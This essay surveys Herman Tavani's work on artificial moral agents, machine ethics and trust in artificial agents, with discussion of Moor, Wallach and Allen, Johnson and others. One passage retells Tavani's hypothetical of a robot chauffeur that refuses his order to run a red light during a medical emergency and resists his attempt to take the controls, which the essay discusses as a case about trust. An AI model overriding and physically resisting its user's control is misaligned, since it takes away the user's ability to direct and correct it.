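# Herman Tavani on artificial moral agents and machine ethics

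## Tavani's career, his textbook and the basic terms of machine ethics

Herman T. Tavani is a philosopher of computer ethics, the field that studies moral questions about computers and their use. He has taught at Rivier University in Nashua, New Hampshire, since 1980 and is now professor emeritus there. He retired from full-time teaching in 2011, according to the university's *Dr. Herman T. Tavani*. He is a past president of the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT) and has been book review editor of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* since 1998. In 2019 he won the Weizenbaum Award for 25 years of work in computer ethics. According to INSEIT's *Weizenbaum Award*, the society gives the prize every two years for research, service and vision, in memory of Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later became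 a leading critic of artificial intelligence.

*Professor Herman Tavani's Home Page* lists nineteen research articles since 2010, about a third of which concern artificial agents, autonomous systems or robots. Much of the rest is about privacy, search engines and the methods of computer ethics. In the papers on machines, Tavani considers whether a machine can be a moral agent, whether people can trust one, and whether people owe a social robot any moral consideration.

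### Agents, patients and Moor's four levels

An artificial agent (Tavani writes "AA") is a program or robot that can act, often on a person's behalf. One example is a program that bids for its owner in an online auction. The word "agent" has no moral meaning here.

A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and that others can hold to account for it. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can act rightly or wrongly itself. Most adults are both. A two-year-old is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. A parent who neglects her wrongs her, but nobody thinks she has done something wicked when she bites her brother. Whether a machine could be a moral agent is therefore a separate question from whether it could be a moral patient. Tavani gives the distinction its own subsection in his textbook.

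"Artificial moral agent" is a more ambiguous term. Some writers use it for a machine that really is a moral agent, answerable for what it does, while others use it for a machine designed to take moral considerations into account, which is a much weaker claim. People who seem to disagree about artificial moral agents are sometimes just using the term in these different ways.

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College who also wrote the foreword to Tavani's textbook, offered a way to sort this out. He set out four levels of ethical agent in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006) and explained them for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009):

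1. An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Robot jockeys in Qatar's camel races qualify, because they reduce the exploitation of children as riders.
2. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. An airliner's autopilot is an implicit ethical agent.
3. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor's example is fictional: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
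4. A full ethical agent can do all that and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something). The normal adult human is the prime case.

The step from the second level to the third matters most for machine ethics. With an autopilot, the engineers did the ethical thinking, and the machine only carries out the responses they built in. An explicit agent would have general principles and adjust them to each case. Moor describes this as the difference between acting according to ethics and acting from ethics. The levels don't rank machines by how morally good they are. A computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam is also on the second level, because it has a built-in vice just as the autopilot has a built-in virtue.

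Moor recommends that researchers aim for the third level. He considers full agency "too high, at least for now" and thinks stopping at implicit agents would be settling for too little. He suggests testing whether a robot can justify its decisions as persuasively as a good human decision-maker would. Comparing its verdicts with human verdicts would be less useful because people disagree about ethics. Passing the test would show that the robot is competent in one area of decisions, but would not by itself justify handing those decisions over to it. For example, a person might have good reason to prefer choosing her own dinner even if a robot could choose it competently.

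This test has held up less well than the four levels. In 2009 Moor could call even a sophisticated explicit agent futuristic. Language models now write fluent justifications for ethical verdicts on request, and often equally fluent ones for the opposite verdicts. A persuasive justification is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because it may have nothing to do with how the machine reached its decision. The four levels clarify the question of whether such a model acts from ethics, in Moor's sense, but they don't provide a way to answer it from the outside. In 2011 and 2012, Tavani joined a further dispute over whether any machine could reach the fourth level.

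### The textbook and its method

Tavani's best-known work is *Ethics and Technology*, a textbook for undergraduates. The fifth edition came out in 2016 and appears to be the latest, since Wiley's listing still shows it, with a softcover date of February 2023. The book aims to introduce students to "cyberethics", the study of moral, legal and social issues involving computers and networks. Tavani prefers that word to "computer ethics", which he thinks suggests stand-alone machines, or a subject only for computing professionals. The first three chapters present a method, the main ethical theories and the rules of good argument, and the other nine apply them to privacy, security, crime, intellectual property, work and other topics. Tavani distinguishes the ethicist, who studies morality, from the moralist, who presumes to have the answers already, and he gives no final solutions to the dilemmas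 he sets as exercises.

The method starts from a standard procedure in applied ethics that the philosopher Philip Brey has described. Steve McKinlay's *Introduction to Cyberethics* (2017), a set of lecture notes on the first chapter of Tavani's textbook (fourth edition), gives the procedure's three stages. The analyst identifies a controversial practice as a moral problem, then clarifies the concepts and checks the facts, and finally applies moral theories and principles to reach a position.

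Tavani draws on two complaints about this procedure. One, from Moor, is that computers keep making new actions possible before anyone has rules for them. Moor calls this gap a "policy vacuum", and it often comes with a "conceptual muddle". For example, when personal computers made software easy to copy, people had to decide what sort of thing a program was before they could say whether copying it was theft. Moor therefore wants the analyst to look for vacuums and muddles before applying any theory.

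Brey objects that the standard procedure begins with a practice people already find controversial and tends to treat the technology itself as neutral. It can therefore miss unnoticed values built into a design. Brey calls such features morally opaque. A surveillance camera in an undisclosed place is opaque in this sense, while one in a known location is fairly transparent. He proposes to "disclose" the hidden features first, which takes computer scientists who understand the system, social scientists who can evaluate it in use, and philosophers who can apply theory. McKinlay reports that Tavani uses this interdisciplinary approach through most of the book.

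Put together with the tools from chapters 2 and 3, the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Identify the practice or feature in dispute, and bring to light anything hidden in it that has moral implications.
2. Establish the facts and clarify the concepts. Look for a policy vacuum, and clear up any muddle behind it.
3. Apply ethical theories, whether they start from consequences, duties, contracts or character, and reach a position.
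4. Check the argument for that position: do the premises support the conclusion, and are they true?

Search histories are a convenient test case because McKinlay mentions search engines as a technology that looks benign and has opaque features. Suppose a company records every query its users type. Users see the search box and the results but not the record, so the first step is to disclose the record and how the company uses it.

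The second step begins with the facts of how long the company keeps the record, whether it attaches names and who can read it, and then turns to the concepts. Tavani distinguishes three kinds of privacy: freedom from intrusion, freedom from interference in one's personal decisions, and control over the flow of information about oneself. Nobody has broken into the user's house or stopped her from choosing anything, so her complaint is mostly about the third kind. There is also a muddle over whether a query is more like a private letter or a shop's record of a sale, and people's views about who may keep it will depend on which comparison they accept. The rules also differ by place. When Tavani wrote, Europeans had a "right to be forgotten", which allowed them to have some online personal information erased, but Americans did not.

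The analyst next applies ethical theory. A utilitarian would weigh better search results for millions of people against the damage from a leak. Someone who thinks in terms of duties would ask whether the company is using its customers merely as a means. The analyst might side with the company, arguing that the users agreed to the terms, that people who agree to a practice have no complaint against it, and that the users therefore have no complaint. This argument fails at the fourth step of the analysis. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is doubtful if hardly anyone read the terms, and the second is doubtful if the terms did not say what the record would reveal. The analyst must then find a better argument or change position.

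The first two steps and the last were the most useful in this example. The third is weaker because the theories can disagree and the procedure contains no obvious rule for choosing between them. Tavani recognizes this problem, and he ends his chapter on theories with the "just-consequentialist" theory, Moor's attempt to combine elements of the competing theories. A student who rejects the combination still has no obvious rule for choosing, though she has a clearer view of what she disagrees about. In a 2015 manuscript, Simon Jones, a computer scientist at Middlesex University, critically reviews a framework for teaching computer ethics that he says a dozen texts share, including Tavani's.

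### Artificial intelligence in the book, and the later revisions

Tavani splits the material on machines between the last two chapters. In chapter 11 he introduces artificial intelligence through the Turing test (can a machine pass for a person in conversation?) and John Searle's "Chinese room" argument, a thought experiment against the idea that running a program amounts to understanding. He then asks whether some highly sophisticated AI entities might deserve a degree of moral consideration, which would mean that people have obligations to them too.

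Chapter 12, on emerging and converging technologies, has separate sections on autonomous machines and machine ethics. In it, Tavani asks whether people should develop autonomous machines that can make moral decisions, and whether people could trust such machines to always act in their best interests. He borrows his definition of machine ethics from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose book *Moral Machines* he reviewed in 2011. In their definition, machine ethics moves the focus from what people do with computers to "what machines do by themselves". Tavani treats it as an emerging field that overlaps with cyberethics, or is perhaps a subfield of it.

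Tavani kept working on the method after the fifth edition. In June 2017 he gave a keynote address in Turin on "Incorporating a Critical Reasoning Component into the ICT-Ethics Methodological Framework" (ICT is information and communication technology), and a paper with the same title appeared that year. The textbook already had a full chapter on critical reasoning, including a seven-step strategy for evaluating arguments. The paper proposes making critical reasoning a component of the field's framework. "Expanding the ICT-Ethics Framework in an Era of AI" followed in the *Journal of Information Ethics* in 2020. In November 2021 he gave two remote talks, one on expanding the "standard" applied-ethics framework for emerging technologies and one on a "dynamic ethics" framework for analysing them. The idea of a dynamic framework goes back at least to the textbook, where he closes chapter 12 with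 one to guide researchers and inform policy makers while a technology is still in development.

Tavani thinks traditional ethics mostly works for modern technology and needs expanding, whereas the philosopher Hans Jonas had called for a new ethics. In the preface to the fifth edition, Tavani writes that many of the ethical issues around new technologies are basically variations of existing problems, such as those about fairness or obligations to help people in need, and that "we should not infer that the moral landscape itself has been altered". He grants that many emerging technologies do not at first fit easily into conventional ethical categories, but one of his main aims in the book is to show that standard concepts and theories can handle them.

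Walter Maner, another computer ethicist, had argued that computers created moral problems that did not exist before them and could not have existed without them. Tavani replies that a technology can have unique features without raising unique ethical issues. One case in the fourth edition of his textbook concerns a girl who took her own life after an older person used a false identity to abuse her on MySpace. The site brought new anonymity and ease to a familiar kind of cruelty.

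That reply shows that Maner's conclusion doesn't follow from his argument, but the conclusion could still be true for other reasons. The reply is most convincing for privacy, theft and bullying, where people still do the wrong and use the computer as a tool. Machine ethics is a harder case for Tavani because the traditional ethical theories assumed that whoever acts, and whoever is responsible for the act, is human.

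## 2011 and 2012: can a machine be a moral agent?

Tavani took up that harder case in 2011, in a review essay for the journal *Minds and Machines* on the book *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2009). Wendell Wallach, a lecturer at Yale's center for bioethics, and Colin Allen, a philosopher then at Indiana University, wrote the book to help engineers build machines that take moral considerations into account. Tavani asked whether such a machine would be a moral agent, a question he thought they had skipped.

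### What Wallach and Allen proposed

Their argument starts with software that already makes decisions affecting people. One example is the 2003 blackout in the United States, when control systems at power plants started shutdown procedures and left people almost no time to step in. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, give a less serious one. Allen had driven from Texas to California without using a certain credit card. When he tried to buy fuel with it, the card company's computer had flagged his account as suspicious, and he had to phone a human agent to get the flag removed. A similar decision by an automated medical system could deny someone a life-saving operation.

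Engineers can foresee every situation a simple machine will face and program a response to each. They often can't do this for a complex machine, because different teams write different parts and perhaps nobody fully understands how the whole will respond to something new. Allen and colleagues therefore want to build machines that can assess for themselves whether their options are ethically acceptable.

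Wallach and Allen call this ability "functional morality". A machine that has it monitors and adjusts its own behavior in light of the harm it might do or the duties it might neglect. Functional morality depends on how far the machine acts without human supervision and how sensitive it is to ethical considerations, both of which are matters of degree. In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen say that engineers need to start building functional morality now, even if full moral agency for machines is a long way off.

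One way to build it is top-down, by programming a moral theory or a set of rules into the machine. Wallach explains in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* why this is hard. To work out which action does the most good for the most people, a computer would need extensive knowledge of the world, of human psychology and of the effects of each option, and the calculation would be enormous. A short list of rules can also fail. For example, Asimov's robots must obey humans, but that rule doesn't specify what a robot should do when two humans give it conflicting orders.

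The bottom-up alternative is to let the machine learn right and wrong roughly as a child might, by trying out actions and receiving rewards for the good ones. Wallach thought the learning algorithms of 2009 fell far short of what very young children can do.

Hybrids combine the two, and Wallach and Allen considered them the most promising. In *Making Moral Machines*, the philosopher Paul Formosa and the computer scientist Malcolm Ryan describe a hybrid that the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed for military robots. Arkin programs in the rules of war as constraints and adds a module that can tighten them based on the results of the robot's actions.

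### Tavani's complaint

In a note to the review, Tavani compares this scheme with Moor's four levels. An autopilot has some functional morality in Wallach and Allen's sense, though it has little sensitivity to ethical values. In Moor's scheme, it is an implicit ethical agent. If a fixed safety routine is enough for some functional morality, then a machine can have it without reasoning about ethics, let alone being answerable for anything.

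In 2018, Tavani restated his main criticism that Wallach and Allen seem more concerned with whether artificial agents can make good moral decisions than with whether they can be genuine moral agents. He considers the second an important philosophical question, while they consider it a distraction from designing machines that "act appropriately in morally charged situations".

Whether a machine makes good decisions is a separate question from whether it is a moral agent, so even a perfect record of good decisions would not answer Tavani's question. Suppose a hospital robot always brings medicine to the neediest patient first. Its decisions are good, but it might be no more answerable for them than a lock is for keeping out burglars. And a person who makes terrible decisions is still a full moral agent, which is why others can blame her.

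Still, Wallach and Allen were aware of it. Wallach lists, among the field's open questions, whether a moral agent must be conscious and what faculties it needs before others can hold it responsible. Allen and colleagues say it is important to defer such questions, because the engineering task is only to get machines to act *as if* they were moral agents. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Allen compared artificial moral agents to artificial sweeteners, which aren't the same as sugars. He said that whether they would ever become as capable as biological moral agents was a question for science fiction and futurism. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) wrote that even machines that could follow moral principles were a remote prospect. Tavani is therefore objecting to a deliberate postponement, and his objection is convincing only if postponing the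 question does some harm.

### What a moral agent needs

Philosophers had been arguing over the postponed question for several years. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set a low standard for moral agency. On their view, an artificial agent is autonomous if it interacts with its environment, can change its own state without outside prompting, and adapts its behavior through experience. If its actions can also do moral good or harm, it is a moral agent, even if it has no mind.

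Deborah Johnson replied in 2006 that computer systems are "moral entities but not moral agents". She agrees that they make a moral difference in the world but denies that they have the freedom an agent needs. According to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, two of her conditions are that the agent has internal mental states, including intentions, and that those states cause what it does. Kenneth Himma, with whom Tavani edited a handbook of computer ethics, argued in 2009 that artificial agents are not moral agents because they lack consciousness and intentionality.

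A spam filter that learns from its user might one day delete a message about her biopsy. It interacts with her, updates itself and adapts, and it has done harm, so Floridi and Sanders can call it a moral agent. Johnson would say that the filter intended nothing, and would look for responsibility among the people who designed and installed it. Himma would say that the filter can't do wrong because it isn't conscious. They could all agree on exactly how the filter works, but they disagree about what the term "moral agent" should require, so examining the code more closely won't settle the matter.

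An advantage of the low bar is that it lets people describe a harm as moral even when no single person did anything wrong, which is common enough with large systems. But it fits badly with the idea that others can hold a moral agent to account. The user can correct or delete the filter, but she could do the same with any faulty product. Johnson's view makes it harder for a company to blame its software. The weak point of her view is its reliance on freedom, since philosophers have never agreed on what freedom is or whether humans have it. Himma's condition is clearer but hard to apply, because nobody has a reliable way to check for consciousness from the outside.

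### Tavani's own position

Tavani published "Ethical Aspects of Autonomous Systems" in 2012, and in 2018 he brought together the view he had developed in his earlier work. He starts with the most basic kind of artificial agent, which only has to act, so even a thermostat can count as one. A rational artificial agent must be able to decide whether to act and, if it has more than one option, which act to carry out. Some rational agents are not autonomous, and some are not moral agents. To be a moral agent, a rational agent needs at least some autonomy in making decisions.

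An online auction program seems to pass the test for rationality because it decides whether to bid and how much. But it may only be comparing a price with a limit its owner set. If that counts as deciding, then a thermostat that chooses between heating, cooling and doing nothing also passes, and the test excludes little. If it doesn't count, Tavani would have to say what deciding involves beyond selecting an option, which would reopen the argument about minds and intentions.

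Tavani takes a middle position on autonomy. Floridi and Sanders think some artificial agents can be fully autonomous. Tavani claims only that some are autonomous in a "functional sense", meaning that they operate with limited independence. He doesn't claim that they have free will. This seems right as a description. A trading program acts without anyone approving each trade, and treating it like a hammer would be misleading. But Johnson could accept all of this and still deny that the program is a moral agent, since the freedom she has in mind is more than independent operation.

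Tavani leaves open whether some robots might one day qualify as moral agents, and he reports Moor's view that no full ethical agents exist now and perhaps none ever will. He criticized Wallach and Allen for passing over this question, which is a little awkward because he doesn't answer it either. He could reply that he does discuss it and says what an answer would have to cover. In the notes to the 2011 review, he also raises the question of whether machines might be moral patients and cites Hans Jonas on new objects of moral consideration. He later returned to both.

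### Can the design work wait?

Wallach and Allen reply that people need protection from badly behaved machines whether or not those machines are moral agents. Allen and colleagues grant that a system that ignorantly causes harm might be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, but that doesn't help the people it harms. They disagree among themselves about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but agree that the design work can go ahead either way. They are surely right about most design decisions. A robot that hands out medicine, for example, should check for allergies whether or not Himma is right about consciousness.

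The reply is weaker where design depends on who will answer for an accident. Peter Danielson made this point in his 2009 review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Wallach and Allen had written that questions about accountability offer no obvious solutions to the technical problem of building the machines. Danielson's counterexample is the "black box" data recorder, which is increasingly common in trucks but rare in private cars. A fleet owner wants to know what the driver did, but a private owner is usually the driver and has little interest in paying for evidence against himself. Who is responsible therefore affects what engineers should build. Likewise, if a robot can't answer for its actions, some person must, and that person will need records and a way to intervene.

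This gives Tavani's complaint some limited practical weight. A legislature can make the owner liable without first deciding whether the robot is conscious. Designers need to know who is accountable, and they can often find that out from the law or a contract.

Danielson's complaint is nearly the opposite of Tavani's. He welcomes functional morality because a higher standard, such as full conscious agency, would rule out artificial moral agents from the start. He thinks Wallach and Allen rely too much on philosophy and on the human case. They concluded that moral theories are computationally unworkable for real-time decisions. Danielson answers that two programmers, Pereira and Saptawijaya, had already implemented the doctrine of double effect in logic code. Under this doctrine, roughly, a harm may be permissible as a side effect of doing good but not as the means to it. He also thinks the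 stress on autonomy makes people overlook simpler solutions. Elevators, for example, are a kind of robot train, but they have no trolley problems because the shaft keeps everyone off the track. For the foreseeable future, he would rather learn from dogs, which people can trust to follow some rules while the owner stays responsible.

Wallach and Allen also caused confusion by setting aside the question of agency but keeping the word "agent", which left readers to supply its meaning. This confusion is probably the best evidence for Tavani's side. Pritchard (2012), in *Moral Machines?*, takes artificial moral agents to be machines that others can hold morally accountable. He then asks what moral upbringing a half-formed one would get, given how seriously people take the moral education of children. That is a good question about an accountable machine, but it would be strange to ask it about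 an autopilot. Danielson had read Wallach and Allen's book as being about machines that regulate their own behavior. More than a decade later, Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, still found it unclear whether some critics of machine ethics were denying only that machines could be full moral agents or also that they could be "functionally moral systems".

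### Should anyone build them?

Later critics asked whether engineers should build such machines at all. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) use "artificial moral agents" to mean robots that reason morally about more than safety and security, without a person's input at the time. They examine the reasons machine ethicists give for building these robots and reject each one.

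One reason given for building robots that are moral agents is that they are inevitable, because robots are entering hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally charged place without having a moral role. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and advises the operator, who still makes the decision. Similarly, a therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

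Another reason for giving robots moral reasoning is to prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people already manage dangerous machines by adding safety features, such as guards on lawn mowers, or by restricting where the machines go, as when chainsaws are kept out of daycare centers. If the aim is safety, they argue, engineers should call the robots "safe" rather than "moral", a word that invites users to think the robot cares about them. They also find two of the usual reasons hard to reconcile. Machine ethicists say that robots need moral reasoning because their behavior is becoming unpredictable, and also that moral reasoning will lead the public to trust them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that people would trust something unpredictable. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while research continues.

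Formosa and Ryan accept that a toaster only has to be safe. They argue that safety isn't enough when a machine could rescue someone but does nothing, when it must weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with some other value. A care robot designed only for safety might press a patient to take her pills after she has decided not to. To respect that decision, the robot has to give weight to her autonomy as well as her health. They add that a machine needs to make such judgments itself only when passing them to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

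Their other main example is less convincing. They imagine a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves toward the smaller number. They class it as a simple explicit ethical agent. But the engineers have already decided that fewer deaths are better, and the car only counts, so by Moor's standard it looks closer to the autopilot. Formosa and Ryan allow that the line between the two levels is unclear in marginal cases, and this seems to be one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could call the car a safe machine with a controversial safety rule.

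The patient with the pills is a harder case for them, because her right to refuse isn't a matter of safety. But a refused pill is rarely an emergency, so the robot could usually call a nurse. The case for artificial moral agents is therefore strongest for decisions that are too urgent to refer to a person and too varied to settle in advance. Such decisions exist, but there are fewer of them than the phrase "robots in morally charged situations" suggests. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, since the moratorium would cover only commercial products and Formosa and Ryan want to judge each use in its context. Machine ethicists don't all agree with each other either. Poulsen and several colleagues each gave a separate opinion in a joint reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins (Poulsen 2019). Poulsen thinks that robots should reason explicitly about ethics where this is possible and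 sensible, and that it isn't sensible where the robot's ethical decisions would interfere with safety measures and hurt someone.

Formosa and Ryan treat responsibility much as Wallach and Allen do. They mostly set conscious machines aside and treat any gap in responsibility as a practical problem. For example, they cite a proposal to make all users of self-driving cars pay a tax or buy insurance to cover the risks. That could compensate a victim without settling whether anyone had wronged her.

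Language models make the older distinctions harder to apply. They learn about ethics from huge amounts of text, which is bottom-up learning on a scale Wallach did not consider in 2009, and developers then add principles. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. According to its announcement, "Claude's new constitution", the document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Wallach and Allen's term for this combination of learning and stated principles is a hybrid. It is also a fairly direct attempt at Moor's third level, a machine that works from ethical reasons. Anthropic generally wants Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical aims when they conflict, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Such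 a model might well be a moral agent by Floridi and Sanders's criteria, at least if adapting within a conversation counts as adapting through experience. Johnson could cite the priority on oversight as a reason to keep responsibility with the company. Himma would still want to know whether the model is conscious, which the constitution can't show.

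## 2011 to 2015: can people trust artificial agents?

In 2011, the year of the review, Tavani published a paper on trust with Jeff Buechner, a philosopher at Rutgers University-Newark. They asked whether people can trust the software they give tasks to or can only count on it to work. They left open whether any machine is a moral agent.

Some influential accounts of trust imply that people can rely on artificial agents but cannot trust them. P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes a person can take toward someone else. With a participant attitude, she holds him responsible for what he does, so she may resent a slight or feel grateful for a kindness. With an objective attitude, she only describes and predicts his behavior. Richard Holton used this distinction in 1994 to separate trust from reliance. On his account, trusting someone means relying on him and being ready to feel betrayed if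 he lets you down. In *Trust in Technological Systems*, Nickel (2011) quotes Holton's remark that a machine's failure only disappoints people, and the philosopher Karen Jones's claim that people can "only trust things that have wills".

A driver whose car won't start may be furious, but the car hasn't wronged her. On Holton's account, she relied on the car without trusting it, and people would rely on any program in the same way.

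### Trust in a whole network

Buechner and Tavani get round this with an idea from Margaret Urban Walker's book *Moral Repair* (2006). Walker describes "zones of default trust", where people feel relatively safe. *Trust in Future IT Environments* quotes her explanation that they feel safe because they know what to expect and from whom, not because they think they are completely protected. Someone walking to the shops pays no attention to the strangers she passes, but if one of them tripped her, she would be indignant, and might only then notice that she had been expecting them not to.

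Default trust is diffuse when it isn't directed at any particular person. In Walker's example, airline passengers expect decent service from whoever is on duty, and a passenger who gets terrible service can resent the airline without resenting the pilot or the clerk.

Buechner and Tavani's argument then goes as follows:

1. Trusting involves a readiness to resent a failure.
2. People can resent an organization or network without resenting any one member.
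3. People can therefore trust a network whose members they couldn't name.
4. Many networks now include artificial agents as well as people.
5. A person who trusts such a network can therefore trust the artificial agents in it.

The first four steps are fairly safe, but the fifth is doubtful because what is true of a whole network isn't necessarily true of each part.

### Five conditions

Buechner (2013), in *Trust and Ecological Rationality in a Computing Context*, lists the conditions that he and Tavani set for A to trust B to do something:

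1. A has a normative expectation that B will do it.
2. B is responsible for doing it.
3. A has a disposition to expect, normatively, that B will do it responsibly.
4. A's expectation can be mistaken.
5. Once these four conditions hold, A develops a disposition to trust B.

A normative expectation is about what B should do, while a predictive expectation is about what B will do. Either can exist without the other. A tenant may be sure that her landlord won't fix the heating and still expect it of him, which is why she resents him when he doesn't.

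In one of Buechner and Tavani's examples, a woman uses a bidding program to buy a camera in an eBay auction. She expects the company to run the auction honestly (condition 1), and the company is responsible for doing so (2). She also expects it to take proper care, for instance if the site crashes in the last minute of bidding (3). She could be wrong, since the seller may be using a second account to push up the price (4). After a few good purchases, she develops a settled trust in the site (5).

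If B is the bidding program, she can predict that it will stop at her limit, and she may say that it ought to stop there. But the program meets the second condition only if a program can be responsible for something, and Buechner and Tavani don't claim that it can. The network meets the condition because it contains a company and its staff. The bidding program therefore qualifies only as part of the network.

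The fifth condition is also odd, because it uses the word "trust" to explain trust. The list works better as a description of how trust develops than as a definition.

Buechner adds that trust must save effort. Nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a task, so a person who trusts someone else with it leaves them to deal with surprises as they come up. Buechner also asks whether a person who must first establish that someone is trustworthy ends up doing all the checking that trust was supposed to save. The question is at least as pressing for software, which people often adopt to save time.

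Lloyd Carr, a philosopher at Tavani's university, Rivier, broadly supports the model but objects to the idea of default trust. In *Trust*, he points out that much of humanity lives with poverty, violence or prejudice, conditions in which distrust may be the more sensible default. He also argues that a default needs no justification, yet Buechner and Tavani justify theirs as a fitting response to safe surroundings. Finally, he doubts that anyone can have a normative expectation without deciding to.

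His point about poverty and violence is good and limits how widely the model applies. The other two objections are weaker. Courts presume innocence by default, for good reasons. People also clearly have normative expectations they never decided on. For example, the woman walking to the shops expects others not to trip her, even if she has never thought about it.

### An experiment with unreliable teammates

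Buechner and Tavani also thought that ethicists could learn about trust from experiments on software. Their main example is a simulation by Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002), in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*, of 60 software agents working as a team for 52 weeks. Each week a scheduler assigned 2,000 tasks, worth 5 to 100 units of income each. Agents then received 600 outside offers that clashed with their existing tasks. The offers were worth 100 to 195 units each, so even the worst offer paid as much as the best task.

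An agent that took an offer defaulted on its task. Another agent did the task if one was free, and otherwise it went undone. The team shared the cost equally either way, and the cost was higher if the task went undone. Sharing the cost made defaulting tempting, and Grosz and colleagues compared two "social-commitment policies" for discouraging it.

Under the ranking policy, each agent starts with a score of 0. Every week the system halves the old score, then subtracts 1 for each default that another agent covered (d) and 5 for each that nobody covered (D):

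s(w+1) = 0.5 s(w) − d − 5D

An agent with two covered defaults and one uncovered default in its first week falls to a score of −7. After a week of good behavior, its score rises to −3.5. The agent with the highest score gets the ten most valuable tasks, the next agent gets the next ten, and so on through the team. The scheduler assigns the remaining tasks at random.

Under the discount policy, the scheduler assigns all tasks at random but cuts each agent's pay for ten of them. A similar score, x, rises by 1 for a covered default and 1.1 for an uncovered one. The agent keeps this fraction of its pay:

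1.04 / (1 + e^((x − 5)/1.5))

The agent keeps all of its pay at a score of 0, about 92% at 2, 52% at 5 and 12% at 8. A second, smaller discount depends on the whole group's reputation.

When deciding whether to default, the agents weighted future income by a factor δ. An expected weekly loss was multiplied by δ/(1 − δ), which is 0.67 when δ is 0.4 and 5.67 when δ is 0.85. Agents could also give weight to "brownie points", a private tally of their own good behavior. Grosz and colleagues looked for the settings that gave a team of identical agents the highest average income, and averaged their results over 30 runs.

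| | Ranking policy | Discount policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best δ | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Best weight on brownie points | 10% | 0% |
| Offers with no replacement free (600 offers a week) | 5.15% | 1.98% |
| Offers with no replacement free (1,500 offers a week) | 47.81% | 5.56% |
| Team's income from its own tasks | Lower | Higher |
| Average income of an agent, outside offers included | Somewhat higher | Lower |

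Agents defaulted less under the discount policy. It raised the penalty for defaulting, and each agent could work out its own penalty fairly accurately. Under the ranking policy, the penalty depended on what the other agents did.

Grosz and colleagues also mixed more and less responsible agents in one team. They had expected the more responsible agents to do better, but the less responsible ones earned slightly more, because they kept their outside income while the whole team shared the costs. But a team of only less responsible agents earned less than a team of only responsible ones.

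Buechner and Tavani value this kind of experiment because researchers can change one or two settings at a time and separate the effect of an agent's reputation from that of the number of outside offers, which would be very hard with people. Buechner and Tavani think this level of abstraction brings out essential features of commitment and trust, but they don't claim the agents have real intentions.

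The experiment shows how commitments can survive temptation and why predictable penalties help. It is less informative about trust in Buechner and Tavani's sense, because no agent in the simulation expects anything *of* another or resents a default. The penalties serve some of the same functions as resentment among people, but so do parking fines, which don't involve trust.

### Levels of trust

Buechner and Tavani kept developing the model, including in a 2014 paper with Judith Simon. In it, the three argue that philosophers have paid too little attention to how trust relates to trustworthiness, according to *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023). A person can trust someone untrustworthy or fail to trust someone who deserves it.

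Tavani gave his most direct answer in a paper he wrote alone, *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics* (2015). He says that people and artificial agents can have trust relationships, and he distinguishes four levels of trust, which correspond loosely to Moor's four levels of ethical agent. He illustrates each with an imaginary scenario.

For example, a shopper may trust an electronic price tag to be right, and a passenger may trust an autopilot to keep the plane level. A patient would trust a care robot with much more if it had to weigh her wishes against her health. The top of the scale is the trust people place in a full ethical agent, which for now means another person.

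*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) describes one of Tavani's scenarios, set in a future self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to a hospital, so he tells the robot to go through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take over the controls. Tavani feels let down, but he concludes that it would be unfair to say the robot had betrayed him, since it "could not freely have done other than what he did". He thinks he may have trusted it more than was warranted.

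The case is slightly confusing because a careful human chauffeur might also refuse to run a red light, and that wouldn't obviously be a betrayal either. A robot that abandoned its passengers would be a clearer test. Tavani's reasoning suggests that he would still feel only disappointment, as long as the robot's programming left it no choice.

Tavani says the levels of trust reflect three variables: how autonomous the artificial agent is, how much risk the person takes, and whether the two interact directly or indirectly. He uses "autonomous" in a functional sense that does not imply free will.

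To try these out, suppose a clinic lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of creams. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, doctors review the decisions after the prescriptions are issued. From then on, they check a weekly sample.

For patient 100, the system has little autonomy and her dealings with it are partly indirect, because its choice has no effect until a doctor agrees. Her risk is small. For patient 101, the same software has more autonomy and she deals with it more directly. Her risk is a little higher, since she may start using the wrong cream before anyone notices. For patient 501, perhaps nobody will ever check the system's choice. All three variables have changed, though the software may be identical and the patients may see the same screen.

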